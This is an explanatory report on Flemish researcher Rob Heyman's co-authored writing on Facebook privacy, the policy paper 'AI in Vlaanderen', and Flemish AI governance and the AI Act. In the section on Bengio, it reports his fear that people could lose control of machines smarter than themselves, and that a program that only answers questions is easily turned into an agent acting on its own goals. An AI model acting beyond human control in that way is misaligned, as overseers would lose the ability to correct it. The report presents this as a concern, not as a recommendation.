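# Rob Heyman's Dutch-language commentary on AI policy, ethics and generative AI

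## Who Rob Heyman is, and his early writing on privacy

Rob Heyman is a communication researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the Dutch-language university of Brussels. He coordinates the Knowledge Centre Data & Society (Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, "the Centre"), a publicly funded reference point for legal, ethical and social questions about AI in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. His early work was on what Facebook did with its users' personal data. Since then he has written, mostly with others, on what AI is, how Flanders should use and regulate it, and how much say citizens should have. Much of this work discusses generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, as ChatGPT does. It also refers often to the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI, which ties the duties of makers and users of a system to the risk of its use.

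### From Facebook to the Flemish AI plan

Heyman took master's degrees in communication sciences and philosophy and finished his doctorate at VUB in 2016. In VUB's *Prof. Dr. Rob Heyman*, he describes its subject as the commodification of personal information in Facebook, meaning how the company turned what people tell their friends into something it could sell, and the effect of this on online communication. Since February 2016 he has been a senior researcher at imec-SMIT, the research institute imec's group on media, innovation and technology at VUB. A year later he also trained as a stakeholder manager at the consultancy Levuur.

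According to his biography, Heyman first maps what happens to people's data and presents the results in plain texts, scenarios and visuals. He then holds co-creation sessions, where people who will use a technology or live with its effects help to develop it. In these sessions he also compares current practice with what users, regulators or developers expect. FARI's *Rob Heyman*, a profile by a Brussels AI institute, describes a similar approach in his later research on other technologies, which uses participatory methods to bring social, legal and ethical values into a project while its makers are still developing the product.

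Research groups at VUB, KU Leuven and Ghent University founded the Centre on the VUB campus, the IT news outlet Computable reported when it opened. They wanted to gather knowledge about the ethical, social and legal sides of AI and to turn their research into readable reports, guidelines and toolkits for companies, policymakers, civil society and the general public. A recent example is Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *brAInfood* (2026), a timeline that shows organisations when each of their duties under the AI Act takes effect, now that the EU has changed some deadlines. Heyman coordinates the Centre, and VUB lists Pieter Duysburgh as co-coordinator.

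The Centre is part of the Flemish AI plan, which the Flemish government launched in 2019 with a yearly budget of 32 million euros: 12 million for research, 15 million for companies and 5 million for accompanying policy, which includes the Centre.

Heyman therefore comments on a policy in which he has a role. Hilde Crevits, the Flemish innovation minister who opened the Centre, said that ethical reflection and frameworks would increase public support for digitalisation and AI. That is what the government thought it was funding, though nothing ties Heyman to her hope. His other work is also close to government. VUB lists him as leader of the sixth round of amai!, a Flemish programme for citizen participation in AI, and as co-author of a March 2026 report on digital transformation in the cultural sector, commissioned for the Flemish government. He and his co-authors are open about such ties.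 *AI in Vlaanderen*, a policy paper by De Moor, De Vos and colleagues with Heyman as fifth author, states under their names that all of them take part in the Flemish AI programme.

Heyman's inside knowledge of the plan is useful, but he also has an interest in certain conclusions, especially that Flanders needs more guidance on AI and more participation, because the Centre supplies both. When he recommends those, it makes sense to look for evidence from outside the programme. His criticism of Flemish policy deserves a little extra credit, since he would be arguing against his own funder.

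### The press record

VUB's research portal lists two press items for Heyman, both dated 13 January 2016. One is titled "Geef toe, uw privacy kan u gestolen worden" (roughly "Admit it, you couldn't care less about your privacy", with a pun on the Dutch word for "stolen"). The other has the same title preceded by "Essay: waarom u uw privéleven te grabbel gooit" ("Essay: why you throw your private life up for grabs"). They are probably two records of one piece.

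The portal files both under "expert comment", without the text or the name of the newspaper or magazine. Heyman may have written the essay or been quoted in it. The headline doesn't show whether the essay defends the claim or attacks it, and editors often write headlines. The list contains no op-ed or interview on AI from De Standaard, De Morgen, Knack or any other outlet, but it may well be incomplete, because a university portal is not a press archive.

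Heyman's Dutch-language commentary is mostly in books and policy papers, most of which have several authors. His writing on privacy is better documented than the press list suggests. Between 2011 and 2015, he and his colleagues published a good deal about Facebook, partly in Dutch and partly in English, and a reader can follow their argument from one text to the next.

### Why Facebook is free

The main Dutch text of those years is *hier vloekt men niet, facebook ziet alles* ("no swearing here, Facebook sees everything"), a book for the general public by Heyman, Daems and colleagues (2013). The first half of the title comes from a print that used to hang all over Catholic Flanders, even in cafés. In the book, they ask whether social networks have replaced God's all-seeing eye.

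Heyman wrote the second chapter, "Waarom is Facebook gratis?" ("Why is Facebook free?"), which is outlined in the introduction he wrote with Annet Daems and Dorien Baelden. Facebook charges its users nothing, so it has to earn its money elsewhere, and commercial motives have weighed more heavily since the company went public. Users provide personal data instead of money. Facebook builds profiles from the data and uses them to personalise advertising and filter what each person sees. Small changes to the settings and terms of use keep extending its control over the data and over what people produce, select and spread.

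Even so, the authors wanted readers to enjoy Facebook knowingly, not to leave it. The book's introduction says explicitly that it is not a manifesto against social networks, and it places the truth about new media somewhere between the utopian and dystopian accounts.

Heyman (2011) had made the point about filtering earlier, in the announcement of a guest lecture, which described personal data as both a commodity and the input that shapes people's online perception of the world. Its epigraph was a remark by Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, that a squirrel dying in front of your house may be more relevant to you right now than people dying in Africa. If a company ranks news by relevance in this sense and uses personal data to determine relevance, what its users learn about the world depends in part on what it has recorded about them. This worry applies even without the leaks or snooping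 by strangers that most people associate with "privacy".

In *Social Media, Delinguistification and Colonization of Lifeworld* (2015), Heyman and Jo Pierson, who also worked at VUB and co-wrote much of Heyman's early research, described the worry in the terms of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas distinguished the lifeworld, where people reach an understanding by talking to each other, from the systems of market and state, where money and power steer what people do and talk becomes unnecessary. He feared that the systems would take over parts of the lifeworld. Heyman and Pierson built on this to examine how social media interfere with the balance between private, commercial and public space.

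Heyman and five others from VUB and KU Leuven wrote *From social media service to advertising network* (Van Alsenoy, Verdoodt et al., 2015), a draft report on Facebook's new terms. The Belgian Privacy Commission, then the data protection authority, had ordered it. The report gives the "like" button as an example. When someone clicked it to show her friends that she enjoyed something, Facebook could put her in an advertisement called a Sponsored Story. In 2015 the only way to stay out of these was to stop liking things altogether.

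I think the most useful idea in this early work is the distinction between two kinds of privacy that companies, and sometimes researchers, treat as one. Heyman, De Wolf and Pierson (2014) draw it in *Evaluating social media privacy settings for personal and advertising purposes*. The first kind is privacy towards other users. A person behaves a bit like an actor in front of an audience and wants to control who is watching, allowing friends, for example, but not a boss. The second is privacy towards third parties such as advertisers. An automated analysis uses data in place of the person, without anyone watching in the ordinary sense, and produces an audience that the company can sell.

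The three researchers then applied this distinction to the settings of Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter and drew up a flowchart of what users could control. Users had more options for protecting their privacy from other users than from third parties or the service itself. Somebody could therefore work through every menu, hide her photos from her employer and feel that she had taken care of her privacy, yet change little about what the company did with her data. The researchers studied only the settings, and said that what users expect in the two situations still had to be compared.

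*An Explorative Mapping of the Belgian Social Media Marketing Value Net* (Heyman and Pierson, 2014) reports that experts from sector organisations and marketing companies confirmed they could use many kinds of personal information, but in practice used only four: age, gender, location and language. They found the rest unreliable, were unsure of the law, and feared scaring off customers with intrusive questions. Facebook itself was collecting far more. The 2015 report describes this collection expanding to more sources (Instagram, WhatsApp, data brokers, websites with a "like" button) and more detail about each person.

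### Do people not care about their privacy?

The 2016 headline is a blunt version of a common view, whoever held it. Supporters of this view argue that people who really minded about privacy would change their settings or leave. According to the 2013 book, 62.9% of Flemings had a Facebook account, and 56.6% of those on social networks said they couldn't go a day without social media. Many people say they worry about privacy but keep posting, which researchers call the privacy paradox.

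That follows only if people know what they are accepting and can refuse it without losing too much. Van Alsenoy and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either condition holds.

On knowledge, they cite research that people rarely read privacy notices, let alone understand them. Facebook's statement of rights and responsibilities had 30 links to 16 different pages, and its data policy had 26 links to 18 pages, most of which linked to further pages. Even someone who followed the links would have found only broad purposes such as "Provide, Improve and Develop Services". *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook* (Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension and a survey of 195 users to compare the settings people expected to have with the ones they had. Where the two differ, we cannot infer what a person prefers from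 the fact that they left a setting unchanged.

Refusing was also difficult. A European user who did not want Facebook to use her activity on other sites for advertising had to go through six steps, using an advertising industry body's website where she could opt out of companies one by one or all together. Facebook offered no opt-out of its own for Sponsored Stories or for the sharing of location data. For many other uses of their data, users could only accept or stay off Facebook, which is hard when "everyone is on it". The Article 29 Working Party, in which the EU's data protection authorities then met, had also noted that some teenagers will accept behavioural advertising so as not to be left out. Some people had never chosen anything, so their silence can hardly count as indifference. In May 2015 the Privacy Commission objected to the way Facebook tracked internet users, including people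 who were not members, as Eeckhout (2015) reported.

There is also some evidence that people react when they can see what is happening to their data. In 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, which told users' friends what they had looked at or bought on other websites unless they took steps to stop it. Fierce opposition and then a class action followed, and in 2009 Facebook announced the end of the service. Under Heyman's own distinction, however, this example is weaker evidence because Beacon exposed people to their friends. The protest shows that they cared about privacy towards other users, but not whether they would have minded if the same data had gone quietly to an advertiser. The Belgian marketers' fear of intrusive questions is more relevant to privacy towards advertisers, though it is only evidence of what marketers believed about their customers.

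The reply therefore shows only that inaction under these conditions is weak evidence of indifference. Inaction isn't evidence of hidden concern either. Some users, fully informed and with an easy way to say no, might still consider personalised advertising a fair exchange for a free service. Finding out would require offering them that choice separately from access to the network, as the Working Party had proposed doing with a pop-up box. If most people clicked yes, the headline would be much more plausible.

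Under the EU directive then in force, consent had to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the report concludes that Facebook's opt-out for advertising failed that standard. This legal argument doesn't depend on how many people care about privacy, since anyone who does is entitled to a real choice.

The remedy depends on which half of the reply is stronger. If people lack knowledge, the remedy is education, and the 2013 book is largely an attempt at that, with a decision tree for safer use. According to his biography, Heyman also wants "to get people to understand what happens with data". But his work with De Wolf and Pierson points to a limit of education, since people can't learn to use a setting that the company hasn't built. Most of the demands in the 2015 report are therefore addressed to Facebook. They include location settings inside the app that are off by default, and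 a way for users to see where their name and picture have appeared in promotional content.

Heyman has also pointed to a third obstacle. Facebook has "a hidden power, that we all just take for granted", he told VUB in an undated interview. He said companies present one future as the future, and nobody asks about alternatives, until it becomes "almost unthinkable to imagine another future". A person may know what happens to her data, and may even have found the right settings menu, and still do nothing because she assumes the arrangement can't be changed. A guidebook or a better default does little about that. Asking people what they want before a technology is finished might help, and Heyman turned to this kind of research after his doctorate.

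## What AI is, and what Flanders should do with it

*AI in Vlaanderen*, which Heyman wrote with four co-authors, covers a much larger subject than Facebook: what AI is, where it came from and what the Flemish government should do about it. Bart De Moor, Maarten De Vos and Celine Vens have KU Leuven addresses, and Ann Nowé, like Heyman, works at VUB. Heyman put his name to the paper's views jointly with the other four, and the text doesn't show who wrote which part.

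De Moor, the first author, may have set the tone. Much of the reasoning comes from control engineering, and a footnote on worldviews links to his own web page. He also co-coordinates the Flemish AI programme. *AI als aanjager van verandering*, a position paper from KVAB, the Flemish academy of sciences and arts, includes his piece on how Flanders was doing in AI under "reactions from policymakers".

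The paper has no date and no named journal or publisher. Its authors call it a "bijdrage" (contribution), so they may have written it for a journal or a collection. KU Leuven files it as report 23-30, which suggests 2023, but most of the writing is probably a little older. The authors cite news from July 2022 about a Google engineer who lost his job after insisting that a chatbot was conscious, and they describe the AI Act as not yet final. They mention language models that can write, but not ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022.

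### From flush toilets to language models

De Moor and colleagues start their argument with the word "intelligence". They write that philosophers have puzzled over it for centuries and have at best described it, while scientists and engineers try to measure parts of it. Nobody has a theory of the whole, so they argue that talk about intelligence is speculative, and talk about artificial intelligence even more so.

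They then discuss cases where the word is hard to apply. Termites build towers that regulate their own temperature. Ducks fly in a V because each one saves effort in the slipstream of the duck ahead. A dog learns to fetch a stick if someone rewards it. These cases have counterparts in AI. Evolution inspired algorithms that vary candidate solutions and keep the ones that work best. Many learning programs look for the lowest value of some quantity, much as physical systems tend towards a minimum of energy. In reinforcement learning, a program gets a reward for good results, as the dog does for fetching the stick.

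The authors then turn to machines. A toilet cistern shuts off its own water. Watt's governor, two spinning balls on a steam engine, keeps the engine at a constant speed. Power steering adds force when the driver turns the wheel. The authors say three times that these machines are not intelligent: "Neen, natuurlijk niet" (no, of course not). The machines are examples of automation, and they work by feedback: a sensor measures something, the system compares the measurement with a target, and a valve or motor corrects the difference.

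The authors also see the AI of their own day as automation. Programs that write text or turn a family photo into a Van Gogh are a new kind of automation that can pleasantly surprise us. AlphaFold, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, worked out the shapes of about 200 million proteins, which people could never have done by hand. The authors consider even this a breakthrough in large-scale automation, not intelligence.

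This is the weakest step in the paper. If nobody knows what intelligence is, we can't be so sure that a language model lacks it. The authors also call the human being perhaps the most impressive automated system of all, with hundreds of feedback loops and a brain that does the computing. If so, being automated can't rule out being intelligent, unless we aren't intelligent either. The examples do support the more modest claim that a device can behave cleverly without understanding anything, so clever behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is intelligent.

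### Long roots and high expectations

The authors call AI a system technology, meaning that, like electricity, it spreads through all of society and changes along with it. The Dutch government's scientific advisory council, the WRR, had used the same term for AI in 2021. Energy, computing and biotechnology are earlier examples, and each drew on the ones before it. Newton provided equations for systems that change over time. Later mathematicians found ways to calculate optimal paths, quantum theory led to the transistor, and increasingly fast computers made it possible to learn from large amounts of data.

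AI methods changed too, and the field went through "summers" of belief and "winters" of disbelief. The expert systems popular in the 1990s followed if-then rules, which their makers had to extract from specialists in long interviews. These systems could explain their reasoning. The statistical methods that now dominate derive their results from data, and the authors consider explaining those results an open problem.

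The history is rough in places. The authors say transistor computers built on insights from the Standard Model of particle physics, but a paragraph later they note that computers had used transistors for twenty years before physicists discovered that model's basic laws. The slip hardly affects their main point that AI didn't come out of nowhere.

Their next inference, that this gradual history should "somewhat" temper the sky-high expectations of AI, is more doubtful. A technology with long roots can still advance very fast once the conditions are right. They half concede this when they describe the progress of the past 300 years as exponential, and when they expect system technologies to speed each other up and AI to change society drastically. AI's gradual origins are a good reason to stop thinking of it as magic, but we can infer little from them about how quickly it will improve.

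The authors conclude that "automated" or "assisted" may be a better word than "artificial". Assisted intelligence is technology that supports people's decisions and takes over tedious, repetitive work. They also suggest "augmented intelligence" for AI that combines very different sources of data so that people can base their decisions on better evidence.

Such a name would understandably appeal to people who write about policy, since it leaves a human in charge, but it describes a way of using AI more than AI itself. A hospital can let a program suggest a diagnosis to a doctor or let the same program decide, and calling it "assisted" doesn't determine which. Even the first author doesn't seem to have adopted the name. In *How is Flanders doing in AI?*, a set of slides from a year after ChatGPT's launch, De Moor (2023) still used the term "artificial intelligence", although he put the second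 word in quotation marks.

Policy may not need a theory of intelligence. The authors complain that the definition by the EU's high-level expert group, which speaks of systems that "show intelligent behaviour", is so general that it means almost nothing. The complaint is fair, because the definition uses the word it should explain. Other definitions avoid the word, including the one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That definition appears in VUB's *AI guidelines* (2023) and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. An inspector can check whether a system does that without knowing what intelligence is.

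*Belgian and Flemish Policy Makers' Guide to AI Regulation* (Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, 2022) says more bluntly in its abstract that arguments about definitions often distract from regulation. People make all software, so the law can hold them to account for how they make it, whatever it is called. The guide is the Centre's publication and shouldn't be read as Heyman's own view, but it is a good answer to the paper he co-signed.

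### The foal and the Tesla

The five authors give examples of what AI could do, then write that "we are still nowhere". They say that a newborn foal is many times more "intelligent" than the most advanced Tesla, and that AI is still in its infancy as a science and as a technology.

They don't explain the comparison. Presumably they mean that a foal stands up and follows its mother within hours of birth, on ground it has never seen, while a car needs enormous amounts of data to learn a single task.

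Driving is the obvious place to test this. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo isn't Tesla, so this isn't an exact test of the remark. Still, a reader who took the remark to mean that cars were nowhere near handling city traffic by themselves would have been badly wrong.

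The article also reports that on 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A car can have an excellent record on ordinary streets and still mishandle a situation that most learner drivers would understand. If the foal stands for coping with the unfamiliar, the authors' remark is still partly right.

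Mathematics is harder to fit into the paper's account of AI. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős proposed the conjecture in 1946, and it had remained open since. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. "Assisted intelligence" is a poor description of this result, because the work wasn't tedious or repetitive and the model wasn't helping a person make a decision.

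The authors could reply that this too is just more automation, as they said of AlphaFold, but they could say that of anything a computer ever does. If "automation" covers all of it, we can't use the word to predict what AI will be unable to do, and it gives us no reason to lower our expectations.

In VUB's *Heeft de wereld nog wiskundigen nodig?* (2026), the mathematician Ann Dooms gives a better version of the "assisted" reading. She says that AI can make connections within existing mathematics much faster, while the mathematician determines which new questions and structures are needed. This fits the Erdős case fairly well, since a human did ask the question. It also gives the machine a much larger share of the work than *AI in Vlaanderen* envisaged.

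Their estimate of what AI could do was too low, or at least went out of date within about four years. Their point about definitions still holds. We can't learn what intelligence is from a crash statistic or a proof, and without an agreed measure we can't say whether OpenAI's model is more intelligent than a foal. But a minister deciding whether to allow driverless taxis needs the crash figures, whether or not philosophers have settled the definition.

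### Bengio's change of mind

In July 2023, the Flemish newspaper De Standaard published a much more alarming view of AI. For *Ik heb de gevaren van AI niet ernstig genoeg genomen* ("I didn't take the dangers of AI seriously enough"), Deckmyn (2023) interviewed Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his part in developing deep learning. Bengio feared that people would misuse AI, or build machines smarter than themselves and lose control of them. He said AI was 5 to 20 years from surpassing humans, whereas a year earlier he would have said 20 to 100.

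He had expected language models to fail on questions they hadn't met before, however much training data they had, but he found it hard to make them fail. Researchers barely had to change their method. They made the networks bigger and trained them longer on more data, and the results became astonishingly better. This is hard to reconcile with the Flemish paper's claim that developers still have to program AI systems from the top down and that today's autonomy rests mostly on preprogrammed automation.

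In fairness to De Moor and his co-authors, Bengio's own estimate was much longer at about the time they were probably writing. He told Deckmyn that a psychological obstacle had kept him from seeing dangers that conflicted with his goal. He also acknowledged that the technology might still lack something fundamental, which would allow more time. His forecast of 5 to 20 years covers 2028 to 2043, so it is too early to judge. His warning that capabilities might again grow faster than expected looks right so far.

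Bengio's proposal for safe AI is close to "assisted intelligence". He wanted systems that have no goals or plans of their own, but try to understand the world and help people answer questions. The difference is that he thought engineers would have to guarantee this. He said it is very easy to turn a program that only answers questions into an agent, a program that acts by itself, by asking it which action would best serve a goal and then carrying out the answer. On this view, AI is "assisted" only if somebody keeps it that way, and the five authors don't discuss how to do so.

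Some Flemish politicians now share Bengio's impatience. In a concept note from April 2026, members of the Vlaams Parlement (the Flemish Parliament) warn that Flanders isn't prepared for the changes that AI agents and autonomous systems will bring. They think existing policy can't keep up with AI's development.

It is hard to say whether Heyman has changed his mind since the paper, because there is no known op-ed or interview in which he discusses ChatGPT or generative AI. The closest item is a talk he gave with his co-author Pop Stefanija in January 2024, listed by VUB as "AI for the people? How AI hype spills into people's understanding of AI". So he was still working on inflated expectations a year after ChatGPT, but the title doesn't show what they concluded.

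### Research money and Flemish niches

The paper's recommendations depend little on its theory of intelligence. A government could accept nearly all of them even if it believed that AI will soon outdo people at most things, and it might then want to act faster.

First, the authors ask for sustained investment in basic research. Governments like quick results, but many innovations go back to work someone did out of curiosity. AI still has plenty of open questions, such as why an algorithm arrives at a given answer, or what the mathematical foundations of learning are. The history they recount supports their case only in part. Watt improved the steam engine long before anyone could explain it, and the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was well understood. The authors sensibly describe the relation between science and technology as circular, but this doesn't help a minister decide how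 much to spend on each.

The request is also a mild criticism of the Flemish AI plan. The plan's research part funds "strategic basic research" in fields where Flanders is already strong and companies want it, according to Departement EWI (2024), the Flemish government department responsible for innovation. The plan's overall purpose is to encourage businesses to digitalise and adopt AI. Research that starts from curiosity about what learning is would be harder to fund under this plan.

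The authors' second recommendation is to mix top-down and bottom-up funding, which has worked in Flanders before. Researchers initiated the nanotechnology centre imec and the biotechnology institute VIB, and energy experts initiated EnergyVille. The government then provided substantial money under five-year agreements, with performance criteria that it considers when deciding whether to renew the funding. It agreed the management structure with the people involved. The authors want Flanders to keep this model and to continue investing more than 3% of its regional product in research and development, especially in an economic crisis.

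The model sounds reasonable, but the authors look only at initiatives that succeeded. Others with the same features may have failed, so the list can't show that those features explain the success. They also say that researchers, companies and the government worked out the AI plan together "bottom-up", which is a little awkward because they don't mention citizens.

The third recommendation is to find Flemish niches. The authors are impatient with complaints that Europe has no Google or Amazon of its own, and would rather see Flanders choose applications where it can be good. They suggest cancer diagnosis and intensive care, smart grids, ports and railways, air quality, safety at mass events, and cultural heritage, and call the supply of examples inexhaustible. But choosing a niche means leaving other things out, and their only criterion for doing so is relevance to Flanders.

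General-purpose AI complicates the choice. The authors knew that Google was investing in a system that could handle hundreds of tasks. If hospitals and ports can both build on the same foreign model, Flemish firms may still do well with applications, but they will depend on a supplier they don't control. The paper gives no advice on this dependence.

### Skills, and the companies that use AI

The fourth recommendation combines participation with education. The authors want the "quadruple helix" of research institutions, companies, government and citizens, which cooperate on innovation, to think together about better ways of reaching decisions that are both democratic and scientifically sound. They want this because politicians sometimes take drastic decisions without enough scientific support and citizens get one-sided information. They also say that Flanders runs its own innovation policy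 while the Belgian federal government represents it abroad, and that the two haven't made good enough arrangements for this.

Most of the recommendation, though, is about skills. It cites more than 1,000 AI vacancies in Flanders and Brussels and says too few specialists graduate. KU Leuven's advanced master's in AI produces over 300 graduates a year, some from abroad. The other AI specialisations are part of engineering or computer science degrees and attract mainly men. The Netherlands has a better gender balance, perhaps because universities there offer separate AI degrees.

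The authors say knowledge goes out of date so quickly that people need "subscriptions" to education instead of one-off diplomas. They see lifelong learning as the best guarantee for workers whose jobs disappear. They recall that Watt's governor ended the work of children who watched the steam pressure and adjusted the valves, and that an industry of governor makers then grew up. This example doesn't show that the people who lose the old jobs get the new ones. The authors offer no evidence on how well retraining works, and they admit that Flanders would first have to build the infrastructure for it. If AI moves faster than they expected, that is a bigger problem for this recommendation than for the first three.

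For the situation in companies, they rely on *AI Barometer*, a survey for the Flemish government by Andries, Evens and colleagues at Ghent University, KU Leuven and imec. Only a quarter of Flemish companies used AI. The main obstacles were a lack of knowledge and skills, among existing staff and in recruitment. Companies also found it hard to judge what AI could do for them and whether it would pay. Data protection, unclear liability and ethical concerns played a rather limited role.

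Use has since gone up. In the 2023 edition of *AI-barometer*, Standaert, Lecocq and Andries put the share of companies using AI at 25.5% in 2022 and 32.1% in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but the figures don't show how much of the increase it caused. The share is probably higher by now.

Generative AI may also have changed what companies lack. Typing a question into a chatbot doesn't require a degree in AI, so a shortage of specialists is less of a barrier to simple uses than it was in 2022. Companies still need knowledge to judge whether the tool is worth the money and to notice when its answers are wrong, but much of that is knowledge of their own business, so more AI graduates would help only up to a point.

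The survey found that regulation was a minor obstacle, but legal worries could well move up the list as more companies use AI and the AI Act's duties begin to apply. A company that can't yet see what AI is good for has had little occasion to run into the law, and the Act didn't exist yet when the five authors drew on the survey. Still, at the time they wrote, the finding conflicted with their complaint, in the fifth recommendation, that European rules were making a full rollout of AI impossible.

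## Rules for AI and its use by public bodies

The complaint about European rules comes near the end of "Cui bono?" (Latin for "who benefits?"), the fifth recommendation in *AI in Vlaanderen* by De Moor and colleagues. Most of the recommendation is about what politicians, ethics and the law are failing to keep up with.

The authors want ministers and members of parliament to get proper training in AI and scientifically sound information about it. On ethics, they write that the question is now which choices to make, rather than how to solve something. They don't consider this unique to AI, since energy brought the climate problem and computing brought the privacy problem. AI adds more automation and so gives machines more autonomy, but Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, already wrote about that worry more than sixty years ago.

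In one of their examples, cameras with facial recognition could identify traffic offenders, and the state could then take away "social credits" so that the offenders can't get a loan. The authors also expect an arms race in AI and cybersecurity, if it hasn't already begun. They want parliament to debate where Flanders stands, and suspect that Flanders will have to rethink its naive attitude of "we're not taking part in that", but they don't say what should replace it.

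They see gaps in the law, where anything not forbidden must be allowed. They ask for a balance between regulation and useful applications, but they clearly think Europe has leaned too far towards regulation. They repeat the quip that Americans innovate, the Chinese copy and Europeans regulate, and say that Europe tries too hard to be top of the class.

### Medical data and the opt-out

Their example is medical data. A program that learns to diagnose cancer needs the records of large populations, and the authors say that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is one reason sharing such records has become almost impossible. Most rules require people to opt in, and few do so unprompted. The authors would rather include everyone who doesn't object, as Belgium does with organ donation.

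This is in tension with the 2015 report on Facebook, in which Heyman and his co-authors concluded that an opt-out for advertising didn't amount to valid consent. The two positions can be reconciled, because cancer research serves the public in a way that advertising doesn't, and a legislature can allow the reuse of records on grounds other than consent. The five authors instead say that citizens are often too poorly informed to opt in, but poorly informed citizens won't know that they can opt out either.

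They also call guaranteed privacy and anonymity a "no-brainer" with adequate technical solutions. The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous data, so the law would hardly be such an obstacle if medical records were that easy to anonymise. A rare disease, an age and a home town can be enough to identify a patient. The recommendation is called "who benefits?" but contains surprisingly little about who would profit from the shared records. Who profits was the main question in Heyman's chapter on Facebook.

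The EU has since moved closer to the authors' position. Under its 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space, researchers and companies will be able to apply to reuse health data unless the patient has opted out.

In the paper's sixth and last recommendation, on thinking about the future, the authors suggest that a Flemish council could keep an overview of science and technology and estimate the effects on society. They admit that nobody can see the future, but they think the trends of the past 300 years are informative. Their own low estimate of AI is a decent argument for such a council, provided it revises its forecasts often. The Flemish government has since planned a narrower body, a High AI Council that will advise on the adoption of AI in the public sector, according to Belga's June 2026 news report *Flemish universities to develop AI framework for education*.

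### Who writes the guidelines, and why

Organisations often turn to ethical guidelines where the law has gaps. Heyman has studied these guidelines with Frederic Heymans, a colleague at imec-SMIT. *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance* (Heymans and Heyman, 2024) starts from the high hopes people have placed in guidelines and policy documents to prevent harm from AI or increase its public value. However, these documents have persistent problems.

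The two researchers systematically reviewed the literature on the motives of the parties with a stake in such documents. They draw on the "social construction of technology", a school of thought in which groups with different interests shape what a technology becomes. Their review outlines the disciplines, theoretical frameworks and methods that others have used. They consider the field underexplored and offer the review as a starting point. It is therefore more useful for studying motives than for finding out why a particular software company joined a particular working group.

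The subject is well chosen, though. A company may help write a guideline because it wants its products to be safe, or because a mild guideline could prevent a strict law later. The text might be the same in both cases, but a reader would have different reasons to trust it.

*Verantwoorde AI in het Vlaamse onderwijs* sets out a vision of responsible AI in Flemish schools. Kenniscentrum Digisprong and Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij wrote it with an advisory board from the education sector. The two centres heard every member and looked for as much common ground as possible. They acknowledge that the text doesn't contain each organisation's specific position. A document that everyone can support tends to leave out the points they disagree on, and a school may need rules on those points.

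Heymans and Heyman have also written a values framework, which their March 2026 report on the cultural sector combines with an implementation strategy for digital transformation. According to a Flemish government policy text, a decree gives three organisations (Cultuurconnect, meemoo and publiq) a central role in digitalising that sector. The government's agreements with these organisations run for five years from 2026. It could give a set of values consequences by writing them into agreements like these.

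### A backbone for the government's own principles

The Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij has tried to do something similar for the whole Flemish administration. *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat* ("Give your AI principles a backbone"), its blog post of 23 October 2026, presents a shared view of AI governance, meaning the arrangements that make sure AI systems work as they should. The Centre's partners were UNESCO's Ethics of AI team and the AI expertise centre of Digitaal Vlaanderen, the government's digital agency. The conclusions are those of the Centre and these partners, not necessarily Heyman's own.

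The work was part of a larger project with European funding. OECD's *AI-Ready Flemish Public Administration* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the project's dates as 2024 to 2026. The project uses UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a government is for AI. It is meant to help Flemish administrations apply the AI Act, train officials and improve infrastructure, including cybersecurity. The entry classifies the project as non-binding.

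To find out how the Flemish government sees responsible use of AI in its own administration, the partners spoke to experts and held three interactive workshops. In their view, public bodies must meet a higher standard than other organisations because government decisions have a large impact, government should set an example of reliability and inclusion, and strict European rules apply to it.

Digitaal Vlaanderen's *Principedocument Vlaamse AI-strategie* (2024) set out six principles to guide the development and use of AI. As the Centre lists them, the government wants democratic, trustworthy and human-centred AI, competent and self-aware staff, careful use of data, and attention to people and the planet. To be trustworthy, AI must meet eight conditions, including explainability, human oversight, non-discrimination and privacy.

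According to the Centre, the step from there to daily work is missing. It wants the government to settle which rules staff must follow, how to check that they do, and what happens if they don't. It asks for guidelines, procedures, clear responsibilities, staff awareness and monitoring.

Suppose an agency uses a program to decide which subsidy applications its staff examine first. Everyone there may agree with "human oversight", but officials can do little to put it into practice until the agency decides who may overrule the ranking. Someone also has to record how often that happens. If nobody has overruled the program in a year, either its rankings are very good or staff have stopped checking them, and a manager has to find out which. This work is conceptually simple, but it takes time and somebody has to be responsible for it.

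The Centre's other points are closer to slogans: build locally on a shared foundation, give governance the right weight at the right moment, maintain it throughout a system's life, remember that great AI brings great responsibility, and keep humanity in the loop. The advice about weight is sensible, because a low-risk tool such as a spelling checker doesn't need an ethics committee. But someone has to judge a system's risk before anyone has examined it closely, and an agency in a hurry has a reason to judge it harmless.

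The Centre supplies such guidance itself, but Audit Vlaanderen, the government's own auditor, has no toolkit to promote and raised a similar question. In three audits, it found that public bodies differed in their AI maturity and in their bottlenecks. It then asked whether it was time for a vision, strategy and governance across the whole Flemish government, though it did not present this as a finding.

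### What the AI Act now requires

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has imposed an AI literacy duty on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them in their work. AI literacy means the knowledge and skills that people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks.

*De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen*, an August 2026 information sheet from Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, explains how the AI Act's duty on AI literacy has changed. Originally, organisations had to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The EU then amended the article through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify digital rules. Organisations must now take measures that support the development of AI literacy,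 but their staff don't have to reach any particular level.

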